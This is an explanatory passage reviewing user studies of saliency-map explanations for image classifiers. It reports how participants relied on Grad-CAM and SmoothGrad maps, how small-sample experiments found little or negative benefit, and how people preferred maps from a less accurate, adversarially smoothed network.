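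Some participants relied on the system when they couldn't recognise the photograph. One described "flying a bit blind" and accepted the label "French horn" because they had no better guess. Another found a misleading map helpful until the sharp photograph showed that it marked the wrong place. A third thought a clean map highlighted the wrong thing, then changed their mind when they saw the dog. Average ratings of how well clean maps represented the label rose from 7.7 to 8.3 after participants saw the sharp photograph. People therefore need a map most when they don't know what is in the picture, but their ability to judge the map depends partly on knowing that already.

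Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023), in *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, measured usefulness without relying on ratings. They recruited 43 people with some machine-learning experience and excluded one. In one task, participants predicted whether a network that detects buses and trains would change its answer after a rectangle covering 60% of the photograph's width and 60% of its height was blurred. Some participants saw no maps, while others saw SmoothGrad maps, Grad-CAM maps or artificial "oracle" maps designed to hint strongly at the answer. The maps appeared either only with the practice examples or throughout the task.

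Participants without maps were right 56.9% of the time, compared with 58.3% for those who saw Grad-CAM maps throughout and 68.1% for those who saw oracle maps throughout. Neither gain was statistically significant, but with only about six people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit. In a second task, choosing the better of two networks, participants who saw SmoothGrad maps throughout did worse than those without maps (48.9% vs. 67.8%). This difference narrowly missed the study's threshold for significance.

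The maps may also have distracted people from a simpler pattern. When the network originally answered that there was no bus or train, blurring part of the photograph didn't change its answer. In their written descriptions, 83% of participants without maps mentioned this, compared with 12.5% of those with SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM maps. These percentages also come from small groups.

Bhusal and colleagues asked 65 graduate students with computer-vision experience to rate gradient maps for small images of clothing and CIFAR-10 objects. On a scale from 1 to 5, agreement that the map gave enough information was 2.08 for the ordinary network and 3.33 for the adversarially trained network with smoothing. Agreement that the map made them trust the classification was 2.02 for the ordinary network and 3.14 for the smoothed one. When the students saw the maps side by side, 58% found the smoothed network's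 map easiest to understand, and 15% chose the ordinary network's.

On unaltered images, the smoothed network was about 80% accurate on both collections, compared with about 90% for the ordinary network. Someone who chose between them by their maps would therefore probably have picked the one that makes about twice as many mistakes on such images. The smoothed network does withstand adversarial attacks much better, however, and the participants may have been right to trust the individual classifications.
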